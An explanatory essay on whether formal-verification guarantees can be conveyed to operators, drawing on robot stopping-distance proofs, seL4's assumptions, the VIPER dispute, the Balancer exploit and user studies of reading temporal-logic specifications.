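# Can a mathematical guarantee about a system be conveyed to the people who work with it?

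## What a mathematical guarantee says and what an operator needs from it

A mathematical guarantee about a system is a proved statement that the system, as modelled, has a certain property whenever certain assumptions hold. Engineers have produced such guarantees for operating-system kernels, compilers, aircraft controllers and mobile robots. They usually do this by formal verification, in which they write down exactly what the system should do and then prove, usually with a computer's help, that it does so. The proof covers every case the model allows, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

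Few of the people who work with these systems will read the proof. An operator, someone who has to decide when to rely on a system, learns from a manual or a colleague that the machine is "provably safe" and acts on whatever that phrase brings to mind. The theorem usually covers less than the operator imagines. Over-attribution, the belief that a guarantee covers more than it does, can lead an operator to stop watching the machine when it needs watching. An operator who trusts the guarantee too little does work by hand that the machine would have done reliably.

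### The form of a guarantee

Guarantees all have the form "if assumptions A hold, then model M has property P." The model is a mathematical description of the system and the parts of its surroundings that are relevant to the property. The specification is the exact statement of the property. The assumptions are the conditions that the proof relies on but does not establish, and they may not hold in the real world. The scope of the guarantee is everything it covers.

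Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, base a research programme for AI on this form. They ask for a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which produces a proof others can audit. They argue that any strategy for making a system safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model merely makes those beliefs explicit. This is a fair answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, but an assumption written in a formal language is explicit only to people who can read that language.

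Casual readers of a guarantee first go wrong about its scope. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the code of seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system, which keeps programs apart), behaves exactly as its specification requires. They state almost immediately in their summary that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct. Years later, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick was still correcting the inferences that people draw from the word "verified". Someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only some configurations. Building on a verified configuration does not make the whole system verified, and "verified" does not mean "zero bugs".

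### A robot that stops in time

A warehouse robot carries shelves at up to v metres per second. When its sensor detects an obstacle, up to T seconds pass before the brakes engage, during which the robot travels up to vT metres. The brakes then slow it by at least b metres per second every second, so it travels at most another v²/(2b) metres before stopping. The theorem is that if the robot drives no faster than v, reacts within T, brakes at b or harder and detects every obstacle within its sensor range, and if vT + v²/(2b) is at most that range, then it stops before reaching any stationary obstacle.

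Suppose that v is 2 m/s, T is 0.5 s, b is 2 m/s² and the sensor reaches 2.5 m. The robot needs 1 m to react and 1 m to brake, so the condition holds with half a metre to spare. If somebody mops the floor and the wet surface reduces b to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 m to brake. The total is then 3 m, which is more than the sensor's reach, so the condition fails.

The proof is still correct after the floor is mopped, but it no longer applies to this robot on this floor, so the theorem implies nothing about whether the robot will crash. If the robot happens to react in a tenth of a second, it still stops within 2.2 m. In the worst case, it reaches the obstacle while still moving at 1 m/s.

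A supervisor could get more out of the same inequality by rearranging it to solve for quantities they can measure or change. At 2 m/s, the guarantee holds as long as the brakes achieve a deceleration of at least about 1.33 m/s². On the wet floor, it holds again once the robot slows to about 1.79 m/s.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a worker who walks into the robot's path, because the specification mentions only stationary obstacles. A careful check of the assumptions would reveal the problem with a wet floor, which breaks one of them. It wouldn't reveal this problem, because the robot and the worker can collide even when every assumption holds.

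Published proofs look much like this one, with more terms. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a series of theorems with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that mix software decisions with physical motion. Each of their safety theorems has the shape F → [α]G: every run of the program α that starts where F is true leads to states where G is true. The program α contains both the robot's control choices and the differential equations of its movement. For stationary obstacles, and in the warehouse notation with a for the robot's greatest acceleration, their controller may speed up or choose a new curve only if the distance to the obstacle is more than

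v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT).

Setting a to zero gives the warehouse formula. The extra terms account for the possibility that the robot is speeding up when the obstacle comes into view, in which case it travels further before it reacts and then has to brake from a higher speed. For a robot at 1 m/s that can accelerate at 1 m/s² and reacts within 0.05 s, the required distance is 0.61 m if it brakes at 1 m/s² and 0.33 m if it brakes at 2 m/s². Mitsch and colleagues leave b as a symbol, to fill in from the minimum specification of the brakes or from what the brakes can achieve on the current terrain, so somebody has to make that choice and notice when the terrain changes.

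When obstacles can move, "safe" needs a more careful definition, because no robot can stop a person from running into it. One definition is passive safety, which means that the robot never touches an obstacle while the robot itself is moving. The proof assumes only that obstacles stay below a known top speed, but the robot must allow for the distance an obstacle covers while the robot is stopping. The warehouse robot takes 1.5 s to stop. With a person approaching at 1 m/s, it needs 3.5 m, but its sensor reaches only 2.5 m. Passive safety also lowers the speed at which a robot may travel. In one configuration that Mitsch and colleagues work out, a robot with a quarter of a metre of clearance at a door may pass at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s under passive safety.

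Passive safety also allows the robot to "go kamikaze", as the researchers put it, and stop where an oncoming vehicle has no room left to avoid it. For example, a forklift driver could hit a robot parked across a blind corner without the guarantee being broken. The researchers therefore prove a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves others enough room to brake. This proof needs further assumptions about how quickly the others react and how hard they can brake. An operator can't tell from the word "safe" on a data sheet which property has been proved.

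### Verification and validation

Formal verification establishes that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification describes what people want, which no proof can do alone. seL4's developers warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". They also keep testing code they have already verified, to confirm that the kernel's programming interface is what they intended. seL4's account of the proofs calls this "testing the specification".

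In the warehouse, verification would confirm the stopping theorem. Validation would involve the workers, who would probably point out quickly that they walk about. Validation is harder in other cases, such as the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues observe that people disagree about what counts as harm, and that the consequences of advice depend on many facts about the world. They propose that the specification encode a society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. People with no training in logic would then have to take part in validation, which they can do only if someone has told them accurately what the specification contains.

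The model must also match the world. Formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic", as Mitsch and colleagues write, and they propose programs that compare the robot's behaviour with the model while the robot runs. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, written for readers who know no formal methods, concedes the same limit but argues in favour of proofs that a short, complete list of assumptions is far easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. Verified systems have still failed, typically in places that the proofs did not cover.

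An absolute guarantee covers every run of the model, while a probabilistic one, such as differential privacy or the coverage of prediction sets, limits how often the property may fail. In practice the difference is smaller, because the model behind an absolute guarantee may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if a model is wrong with probability at most q at each of n steps, a property proved for those n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand, that lower bound is 90% after a hundred steps and 37% after a thousand. Mitsch and colleagues make a similar point about their robots. An engineer can take the top speed of obstacles from a statistical range that covers most of them. The theorem still holds for that speed, but in a real corridor the guarantee is only probabilistic, because some obstacles may move faster.

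### Knowing how it works and knowing what to expect

A mental model is a person's working beliefs about what a system will do and when. The psychologist Kenneth Craik introduced the term in 1943, according to Volkamer and Renaud's *Mental Models*, a review of the idea and its use in computer security. Donald Norman added that such models keep changing and need not be accurate, as long as they are functional. His chapter in the 1983 collection *Mental Models* distinguishes the system itself, the conceptual model of that system, the user's mental model and the researcher's picture of the user's mental model. In these terms, a theorem concerns something like the conceptual model, the operator acts on a mental model, and the robot on the wet floor may match neither.

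Security researchers also distinguish knowing how a system works inside from knowing what to expect of it. Akgul, Bai and colleagues, in *Evaluating In-Workflow Messages for Improving Mental Models of End-to-End Encryption*, reserve the term "functional" for mental models that help people decide when to use a system and predict how it will behave. A warehouse supervisor could understand laser range-finding in detail without knowing that the guarantee doesn't hold on wet concrete, while another could know this without knowing anything about lasers.

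Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing a device's inner workings helps people operate it. Forty people learned to use a panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one light flash. Half first studied a diagram of the device's supposed insides, a starship's "phaser bank" in which power flowed through a booster into two accumulators. The other half learned by rote. Both groups received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

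Over three tests, the last a week later, the diagram group carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time and the rote group 67%. The diagram group also found short-cuts in 10% of trials, against 2%. But the diagram did not help with one malfunction, in which the phaser bank itself had failed. A lit indicator on the main accumulator showed that trying the other accumulator was pointless, but most people tried it anyway. After a week, 11% of the diagram group handled this case correctly, against 21% of the rote group. The diagram group was also more likely to give up without pressing the firing button, having wrongly concluded that the device could not work.

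Kieras and Bovair argue that knowing how a device works helps people only when they can infer from it what to do, and their results support this. The device was a toy and nobody's safety depended on it, so the percentages will not carry over to warehouses or cockpits. But most of the errors occurred in the malfunction cases, and a failed assumption is a malfunction of this sort. An explanation of the stopping theorem is worth including in a training course if a supervisor can work out from it how a wet floor affects braking.

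### Four meanings of "conveyed"

Suppose an engineer explains the stopping theorem to the supervisor, who nods. Whether the engineer has conveyed the guarantee depends on what the supervisor is asked to do next.

- Repeating the statement: the supervisor can say that the robot stops before stationary obstacles if its stopping distance is within sensor range.
- Knowing its limits: the supervisor can say that the theorem assumes a certain braking power and does not cover people who walk into the robot's path.
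- Predicting behaviour in a new case: told that tomorrow's loads will weaken the brakes, the supervisor works out that the robot may need more room than its sensor gives it.
- Acting rightly when an assumption fails: the floor is wet, nobody has mentioned the theorem for months, and the supervisor slows the robot down.

A person can have some of these abilities without the rest. People can repeat a sentence that they do not understand, so a quiz on the wording is weak evidence of understanding. They can also know a limit and fail to act on it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports test-track experiments with 106 drivers who supervised a highly reliable automated car. After half an hour, the vehicle in front swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of 76 drivers crashed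 while looking straight at the object, despite the reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits. They saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it, which is the failure to fear with a mathematical guarantee, although the experiments did not involve one.

Volkamer and Renaud help explain why it is much harder to get people to act correctly than to give them knowledge. People may miss a cue because their attention is elsewhere, lack the knowledge to interpret it, understand it but react badly under stress, or distrust its source. Each of these can cause a supervisor with a good mental model to fail. Experience of a system's limits may help more than instruction. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers who ran into such limits trusted the system less and monitored it better than drivers in a companion study who met none.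 This evidence is suggestive at best, because the comparison runs across two studies.

The law, meanwhile, tends to assume that people will act correctly. According to *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the law requires a driver to recognise a system's limitation immediately and react to it, but the researchers doubt that drivers can. A manufacturer that prints the limits in a manual gives drivers the information, but this falls far short of enabling them to recognise a limit and react as the rule requires.

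### Who has to know what

Different people need different parts of a guarantee. Certifiers, who decide whether a system is acceptable for a stated use, need the full specification and assumptions, and evidence that both suit that use. Above all, they need to know what the proof omits, which developers have the least reason to advertise.

Engineers who build a verified component into a larger system need the formal statement of its guarantee because they have to make the assumptions hold. For example, seL4's integrity theorem protects one component's data from another only if the engineer has not given the components write access to each other. The engineer who installs the warehouse robot has to measure the reaction time and choose a braking figure for the worst floor in the building.

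Users, who only use a system or give it their data, can rarely check an assumption and need to know much less. A worker who collects goods from a robot's shelves needs to know that stepping out in front of the robot is dangerous, despite any claim about proofs on its sticker.

An operator's needs are harder to specify. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, describes an operator supervising an unmanned vehicle as it tries to escape a pursuer. The operator doesn't know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions but must judge how far to rely on it, and it would help if the vehicle reported its confidence of escaping. Israelsen defines an "assurance" as any property or behaviour of such a system that raises or lowers a user's trust. That definition is too loose to serve as a goal for conveying guarantees, because a permanently lit green light would meet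 it if it raised trust. The supervisor should trust the system more on the dry floor than on the wet one.

Advice on interface design comes closer. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) recommends that displays show an automated system's current mode, how the system works in that mode, and what conditions will make it switch to another. An equivalent display for a guarantee would show whether the assumptions currently hold, what the robot will do while they hold, and what would make them stop holding.

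Such a display works only if someone knows when the assumptions stop holding. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests notifying people when a system reaches the edge of this domain, or adding a safety margin around the expected conditions. It also says that the edge could be difficult to detect and that validating such domains is an open research question. Operators may therefore have to respect a boundary that engineers cannot yet define with confidence.

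## What a proof leaves out

In the 1980s two philosophers argued that no proof can establish what most people take "proven correct" to mean. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), an address to a physicians' congress on nuclear war, begins with an American warning system that in 1960 signalled a Soviet missile attack when its radar picked up the rising moon. A proof that the system met its specification would not have prevented the false alarm if the people who wrote the specification had also forgotten about the moon.

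Programmers work from a model that omits most of the world, and the specification describes the same model. If the model leaves out something, such as the moon, proving that the program meets the specification won't reveal the omission.

In *Program Verification*, Fetzer (1988) distinguished algorithms from running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and a mathematician can prove that a sorting procedure puts every possible list in order. But whether a particular computer sorts a particular list also depends on its circuits and power supply, which people can learn about only by observation. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

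Some computer scientists were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, accused him of distorting the field and denied that program verification aims at an absolute guarantee. The denial is fair, but it concedes Fetzer's point that proofs are conditional. His argument then counts only against people who present proofs as unconditional, as some did with the VIPER microprocessor.

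A conditional guarantee is still very useful. If assumptions A imply property P and P fails, then either some part of A has failed or the model doesn't match the machine, so people know where to look for the fault. seL4's developers say their proofs imply that the kernel is free of buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and memory leaks, which are all common programming errors.

### Where the bugs turn up

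If this defence of verification is right, the bugs in verified software should cluster where the proofs don't apply. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that run on several computers cooperating over a network and have machine-checked proofs. By reviewing and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers. The bugs arose because assumptions that the verified code relied on didn't hold.

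Researchers found 16 bugs in formally verified distributed systems, located in the specifications, in auxiliary tools and in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system. They also spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, warned that an extract without this second finding might mislead. An operator who hears only about the 16 bugs will trust the protocols too little.

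Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, allow a comparison between verified and unverified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing compilers on random programs from a generator called Csmith and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. CompCert's developers had proved that most of its stages preserve the meaning of the program.

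But CompCert's bugs were outside its "middle end", the stages that transform and optimise the program. *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), a blog post about the work, quotes the researchers' comment that they had found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers but not in CompCert. This is close to the best evidence for verification one could get, because the same tool tested both verified and unverified compilers. It also shows that CompCert's users had reason to worry about the remaining stages.

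Cryptographic software shows the same pattern, with more problems in the specifications. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. The library has 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. The developers twice found bugs in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the stubs.

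Bhargavan also helps to develop libcrux, a younger library from the company Cryspen. Cryspen's *Security Policy* appears under the heading "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library", but Bhargavan acknowledges that parts of libcrux have no proofs yet. In February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software (2026), a firm in open dispute with Cryspen, responded by reporting three bugs, two of them in the mathematical specification of an encryption standard.

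Part of this quarrel is about whether a wrong specification counts as a bug in verified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) of Symbolic Software counts thirteen vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in the specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi has a side in the dispute, but this split fits Bhargavan's own experience with HACL*. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, and says the two projects differ in how clearly they document what their proofs cover.

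### What seL4's developers assume

The table condenses the list of assumptions that seL4's developers publish.

| Subject | What the proofs take for granted |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct. |
| Hardware | The machine works as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it. |
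| Hardware management | The kernel handles the processor's caches correctly, including the one that stores address translations. |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and put it in a consistent initial state. |
| Virtual memory | The developers have identified every condition that memory must meet to behave normally while the kernel runs. |
| Direct memory access | Devices that write to memory without going through the processor are absent or don't misbehave. |
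| Side channels (confidentiality proof only) | The hardware model includes every route by which information can leak. |

Some of these assumptions create work for whoever builds a system on seL4. A network card with direct memory access could overwrite the kernel if its driver were faulty, so the developers insist that someone verify such drivers too. An operator can keep the machine within its operating conditions and avoid plugging in unchecked devices, but only after learning that these things matter. Most operators won't learn this from the published list of assumptions, which is written for readers with a technical background.

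The developers ask others to trust that they have listed all the necessary conditions for virtual memory, because their proof checker can't verify that the list is complete. They admit that they could have made a mistake.

The side-channel assumption is false, as the developers acknowledge: "We know this not to be the case." The confidentiality theorem is still valid, but it shows only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. The model excludes timing, so the theorem does not rule out an attacker learning secrets by measuring how long operations take. Anyone told that seL4 provably keeps secrets should also be told about this exception.

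The list has also changed since 2009, when Klein and colleagues had to trust the compiler. On some processors, an automatic tool can now check the compiler's output against the C code if the kernel was built with the right settings, so users of those builds no longer have to trust the compiler.

The developers treat two further assumptions separately from the rest: that the logic they use is consistent and that their proof checker checked this proof correctly. Both could be false in principle, but the developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead. Bugs in other verified systems suggest that this is good advice.

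### The VIPER dispute

In the 1980s, the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability) for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Microprocessors are too complex to test exhaustively, so VIPER's developers sought to supply a formal specification and a formal proof that the detailed design implemented it, as the sociologist MacKenzie recounts in *Knowing Machines*. The developers kept the chip simple and made it halt whenever it detected an error.

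The sales material described this goal as achieved. Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* quotes promotional literature, some of it from Charter Technologies, that advertised "a formal specification and a proof that the chip conforms to it". Another company wrote that engineers had proven the design correct down to its logic gates. Two of VIPER's designers had already made much the same claim in an engineering journal in 1987.

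Cohn had done the main proofs at Cambridge, under a grant from the laboratory, and knew what they contained. The designers had described VIPER at four levels. The top level specifies what each instruction does to the memory and to the registers that a programmer can see. The "major-state" level splits each instruction into phases, the "block" level describes units such as the instruction decoder and how they connect, and the gate level is the circuit design. A proof that the gates implement the instructions would have to connect the gate level to the top level without a gap.

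Brock and Hunt reviewed the evidence on NASA's behalf in *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) and found gaps at almost every step.

- **Top level to major-state level.** One of the designers had written a proof by hand, but the major-state description was wrong. For example, it checked the previous instruction for illegality instead of the one that the chip had just fetched. Cohn corrected the description and completed a machine-checked proof, which took six months and more than a million steps of inference. But both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, so the proof never had to establish what that unit did.
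- **Top level to block level.** Cohn worked out what every instruction does in the block description but did not finish proving that the results match the top level. Resources were short, and nobody had developed the necessary theory of operations on strings of bits. The designers inspected Cohn's results informally and saw no obvious errors.
- **Block level to gate level.** The designers relied on simulation. When one input to an AND gate is low, the output is low whatever the other input is, so a single simulated case can stand for several real ones. They used more than 6,000 such patterns and caught errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. They never proved that the patterns covered every case, and they simulated the 32-bit arithmetic unit only as eight separate slices of 4 bits.

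Brock and Hunt concluded that "VIPER has not been formally verified". They accepted that its designers had verified it in the traditional engineering sense, by extensive simulation and informal checks. Hunt had earlier verified his own processor, and their review repeatedly compares VIPER unfavorably with that processor's successor. But Cohn, who had less reason to want this conclusion, had already reached a similar one.

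Even a complete chain of proofs would have missed some of VIPER's most important behavior. The top-level specification omits what happens when somebody resets the chip, as well as the chip's ability to stop when the memory fails to respond. An engineer might have chosen VIPER for such safety features, but no proof against that specification could have shown that they worked.

Cohn argues that a proof about hardware can only relate formal descriptions of the chip and of what it is intended to do, and nobody can prove that either description is accurate. While translating the designers' block diagram into logic, Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines, then derived plausible results from the wrong circuit. An unsystematic inspection later revealed the mistake.

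The errors that Cohn's work exposed in the designers' descriptions did not appear in the manufactured chips. The manufacturers seem to have worked from different documents, and they had built and advertised the chips before Cohn began work on the block level. But if mistakes in the descriptions don't reach the chip, correcting them doesn't make the chip any safer.

Cohn therefore asked anyone who calls a system "verified" to state which features the specification omits, how detailed the models are, and what is assumed about the starting state and normal operation. In a formal theorem these assumptions appear as "if" clauses, which advertisers can easily drop. Cohn's list covers nearly everything an operator would need to know besides the theorem, except what to do when an assumption fails.

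John Kershaw, who led the VIPER project, wrote the foreword to the NASA review. He accepted that strict mathematics does not justify claiming a "proof" of any physical device, a point he credited to Fetzer and others. He remained confident in the chip because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests.

MacKenzie (1991), in *The fangs of the VIPER*, sees the controversy as a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". That is true of Kershaw's exchange with the philosophers, but it understates the problem with the sales material. Fetzer's objection would apply to any chip, however complete its proof. But Brock and Hunt found that particular steps were missing from VIPER's proof, which a buyer could have learned without settling any philosophical question.

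### The Balancer exploit

On November 3, 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs as a set of programs on several blockchains. The figure comes from Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Three years earlier, the verification company Certora had examined the type of pool that the attackers emptied. Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reported a proof that the code was "correct with respect to the formal rules" that Certora and Balancer had written.

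A Balancer pool holds several kinds of token. People who deposit tokens receive shares in the pool, and traders swap one token for another at a price the pool calculates. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) lists the two properties the company proved in 2022. Users' shares never add up to more than the total issued, and nobody can create new shares without adding assets to the pool.

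Neither property constrains the price of a swap. When a trader asked for an exact amount of a token, the program multiplied that amount by a scaling factor and rounded the result down, so the pool charged slightly too little. Suppose the trader wants 17 of the token's smallest units and the factor is 1.05. The product is 17.85, but the pool charges for 17, a discount of nearly 5%. For a million units, the discount is less than one part in a million.

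The attackers made the small amounts matter. Balancer let them owe pool shares temporarily and trade those shares for most of the pool's tokens, leaving very little in it. They then exploited the rounding until the shares had lost much of their value, bought back the shares they owed at the lower price, and kept the difference. The source code included the comment "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal". This was also an assumption, but it was written in English and neither proved property tested it.

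The attack therefore fell outside the specification. Certora acknowledges that its properties were too weak to catch the error, and that simplifying the pool's arithmetic in the proofs made them easier but could hide rounding errors. It names two properties that would have exposed the flaw: swapping a token for another and back never yields a profit, and no operation lowers the value of a share.

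Both properties are easier to identify now, after the theft, than they were before it. For the next version of Balancer, Certora did check that swapping back and forth yields no gain, but only for a simplified pool, because the full calculation was too complex for its prover. Trail of Bits warns that the usual rule of rounding in the exchange's favour no longer catches every edge case, and recommends that developers document and test every property they rely on.

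Balancer had made its core programs impossible to change once deployed, so operators of the old pools could fix the code only by launching new pools and persuading depositors to move. The depositors most needed to know what Certora had proved, and a careful one could have noticed in 2022 that neither property involved the price of a swap.

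## Can people read the specification?

Balancer's depositors could have spotted the gap only by reading the properties that Certora had proved. Advocates of formal verification often recommend that a computer check the proof, which may run to a million steps, while people check the much shorter specification. Operators and certifiers would then need no training in proofs. They would read the specification, compare it with what they want the system to do, and object if something was missing.

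Many researchers assume that people can read formal specifications. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, searched a database for papers on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 25 that claimed people can interpret formal specifications. Three cited social-science research to support their methods, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the authors. The few researchers who have run such tests found that people make many mistakes, even when they know the notation well.

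### One formula, symbol by symbol

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "always" and "eventually". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time limits, which makes it popular with roboticists. An engineer who wants the warehouse robot to reach a loading bay safely might write

G[0,60] (d > 0.5) ∧ F[0,60] (g < 0.2)

where d is the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle and g is its distance from the bay, both in metres.

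| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | "Globally": at every moment in the interval that follows |
| [0,60] | From now until 60 seconds from now |
| (d > 0.5) | The robot is more than half a metre from the nearest obstacle |
| ∧ | And |
| F | "Finally": at one or more moments in the interval that follows |
| (g < 0.2) | The robot is within 20 centimetres of the bay |

In English, the robot stays more than half a metre from every obstacle for the next minute, and at some point during that minute it comes within 20 centimetres of the bay.

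The translation is fairly easy, but working out everything the formula allows is harder. It allows the robot to race past the bay without stopping, or to reach the bay after ten seconds, drive off, and hit a shelf in the sixty-first second. A supervisor who wants the robot to deliver its load and wait should reject this specification, but will do so only if they think of these cases.

The engineer could make the robot wait by changing the second half to F[0,60] G[0,10] (g < 0.2), which requires the robot to start a stay of at least ten seconds at the bay within the next minute. If the engineer accidentally swaps F and G and writes G[0,60] F[0,10] (g < 0.2), then at every moment in the next minute, the robot must be at the bay at some point in the following ten seconds. The robot could satisfy this by shuttling back and forth for a minute without ever stopping.

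### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge specifications of this kind. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also emailed formal-methods groups to recruit experts. They classed 13 of the 62 as familiar with formal methods.

Participants first learned the rules of a simple game, the STL notation and how to read a decision tree, and answered practice questions with feedback. In the game, a blue team has to reach a flag on a grid and carry it home while avoiding red players, who never move. Participants then saw a starting position and a specification that restricted the plans blue could follow, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because a plan could meet it and still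 lose. Each person judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, with another $25 for the best scorer.

The specifications came as raw formulas, text, or decision trees, which many researchers regard as easy to interpret. The text format replaced symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line, and used indentation to show which conditions belonged together.

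On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 specifications correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the one third expected from choosing among the three answers at random, but worse than the score of about 50% they would have gotten by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned heavily towards answering "valid". They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. But a specification is valid only if it allows no losing plans, so finding a winning one doesn't settle the question. In the same way, a supervisor can picture the warehouse robot driving to the bay and parking there, which the formula allows,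 without learning anything about the crash in the sixty-first second.

This is the wrong direction in which to err, because the specifications that people wrongly accept are those that permit accidents. An overall score can also hide the problem. If 95 of 100 specifications are valid, a reviewer who approves them all is right 95% of the time and misses every dangerous one. (Signal detection analysis, which separates the ability to tell good from bad from a general readiness to say "valid", avoids this.)

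The format made no significant difference to how accurately participants judged the specifications, although they tended to prefer the text and several stressed how much it helped to see the meaning of the symbols spelled out. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the main difficulty. A reader of the English version still has to search for a losing plan, even if a language model wrote the translation. The length of the specification and the depth of its nesting had no significant effect either, though all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

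People who were familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better (rank correlation 0.28). They were also very confident, about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a manager would learn very little by asking an expert "are you sure?" The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

### Making people work through examples

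If people accept a specification after imagining a single success, making them explore it more thoroughly might help. *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested this with 55 adults and a similar game. A blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red player. Each participant had to judge ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

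A control group examined each specification and answered. Before answering "valid", a second group had to draw three paths for the blue player that met the specification and won, and before answering "invalid", one that met it and lost. A third group did the same, but a program rejected any path that broke the specification.

Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The control group scored 62%, the group that drew paths without feedback 66%, and the group that drew them with feedback 67%. These differences were not significant. Drawing paths increased the time people spent from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40. Only about 15 people remained in each group after the researchers excluded those who gave up, so the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point improvement. It does show that an hour of practice would not make most people reliable.

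The rise from 45% to 65% between the two experiments doesn't mean that people did better. Guessing between two answers gives 50%, and Hurley and colleagues used longer specifications. They found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the bias towards "valid" is less firmly established than the low accuracy. Siu and colleagues did see signs of the bias when they reanalysed data from an earlier experiment on temporal logic.

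Without feedback, 34% of the paths participants drew broke the specification, sometimes by one time step and sometimes because the participant had ignored a whole clause. People who drew paths that met a valid specification were more likely to judge it correctly, but when the specification was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. They could follow the rules well enough to draw winning examples, and then concluded that blue would always win. The exercise may have encouraged this mistake, because anyone inclined to answer "valid" had to draw three wins and no losses.

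One participant used a better method, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or testing lawyers and forensic accountants, who are used to finding loopholes. They also suggest having a computer generate runs that only just satisfy the specification, so that people don't have to invent the borderline cases themselves. Nobody in their experiment tried this, but it addresses people's error more directly than drawing winning paths does.

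### Misreading a single formula

To judge a specification, people have to know what it means and work out its consequences. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the first skill in linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that describes sequences of states without measured quantities or clock times. They began the project after two of them attended a robot planning talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL. Neither the speaker nor the audience, many of whom knew some LTL, noticed it.

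The study began with a round of 90 students to find out which questions caused trouble. It then tested two more groups of students and a group of researchers who had used LTL before. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights.

| Group | Wrong when reading formulas | Wrong when writing formulas |
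|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

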